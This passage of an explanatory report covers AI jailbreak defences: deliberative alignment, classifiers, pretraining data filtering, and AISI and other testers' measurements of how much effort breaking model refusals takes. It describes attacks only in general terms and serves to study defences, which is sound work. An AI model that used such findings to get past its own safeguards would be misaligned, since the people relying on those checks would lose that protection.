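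Developers can also train a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, as OpenAI does with a method called Deliberative Alignment. This training belongs to the later stages of the same recipe and gives monitors more to read. Reasoning alone isn't enough. It slightly increased unsafe answers in the small Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested. AISI lists Deliberative Alignment, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and faster repair of reported jailbreaks among the changes that preceded the recent gains in biology safeguards. Companies adopted these measures together, so AISI's times can't be used to separate their effects.

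Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that a jailbroken model has less to reveal. AISI reported early evidence in 2025 that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones. In October 2026, it published a test of the method on open-weight protein models, which work with biological molecules and don't chat. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effect might not last if someone fine-tuned the model afterward.

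Data filtering makes bypassing a model's refusals less useful but no harder, and it works only for knowledge that a developer can identify and leave out of the training data. It would probably have done little against the plans that GAO obtained, which combined existing information about targets, timing and methods. Much of that information has ordinary uses, and a model that can search the web could look up whatever was filtered out.

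### A common weakness at different prices

Every company's models can share a weakness even though each company sets its own level of security, because the weakness can be easier to exploit in some models than in others. AISI's times and PRISM Eval's counts of attempts show that it is. On the evidence so far, good practice increases the effort an attack takes, sometimes 40-fold or more, but doesn't make attacks impossible.

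A single product could disprove the claim that the weakness is universal by holding out against skilled, adaptive attackers with plenty of time. The newest models haven't faced a public test of that kind. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cybersecurity safeguards disabled to measure the models' hacking ability, so the results don't show how hard those safeguards are to break. Future tests may be harder to arrange. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI access to new models. In November, Gray Swan still estimated that a single attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had a small chance of success, which suggests that an attacker could break it with enough effort.

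It is also unclear whether the common weakness comes from how these models are trained or affects any system that takes its instructions from text. As far as the companies have disclosed, every chat model in AISI's record learned to predict text first and to refuse later. Telling the two explanations apart would require the same testers to spend the same number of hours on a capable model with a different kind of training.
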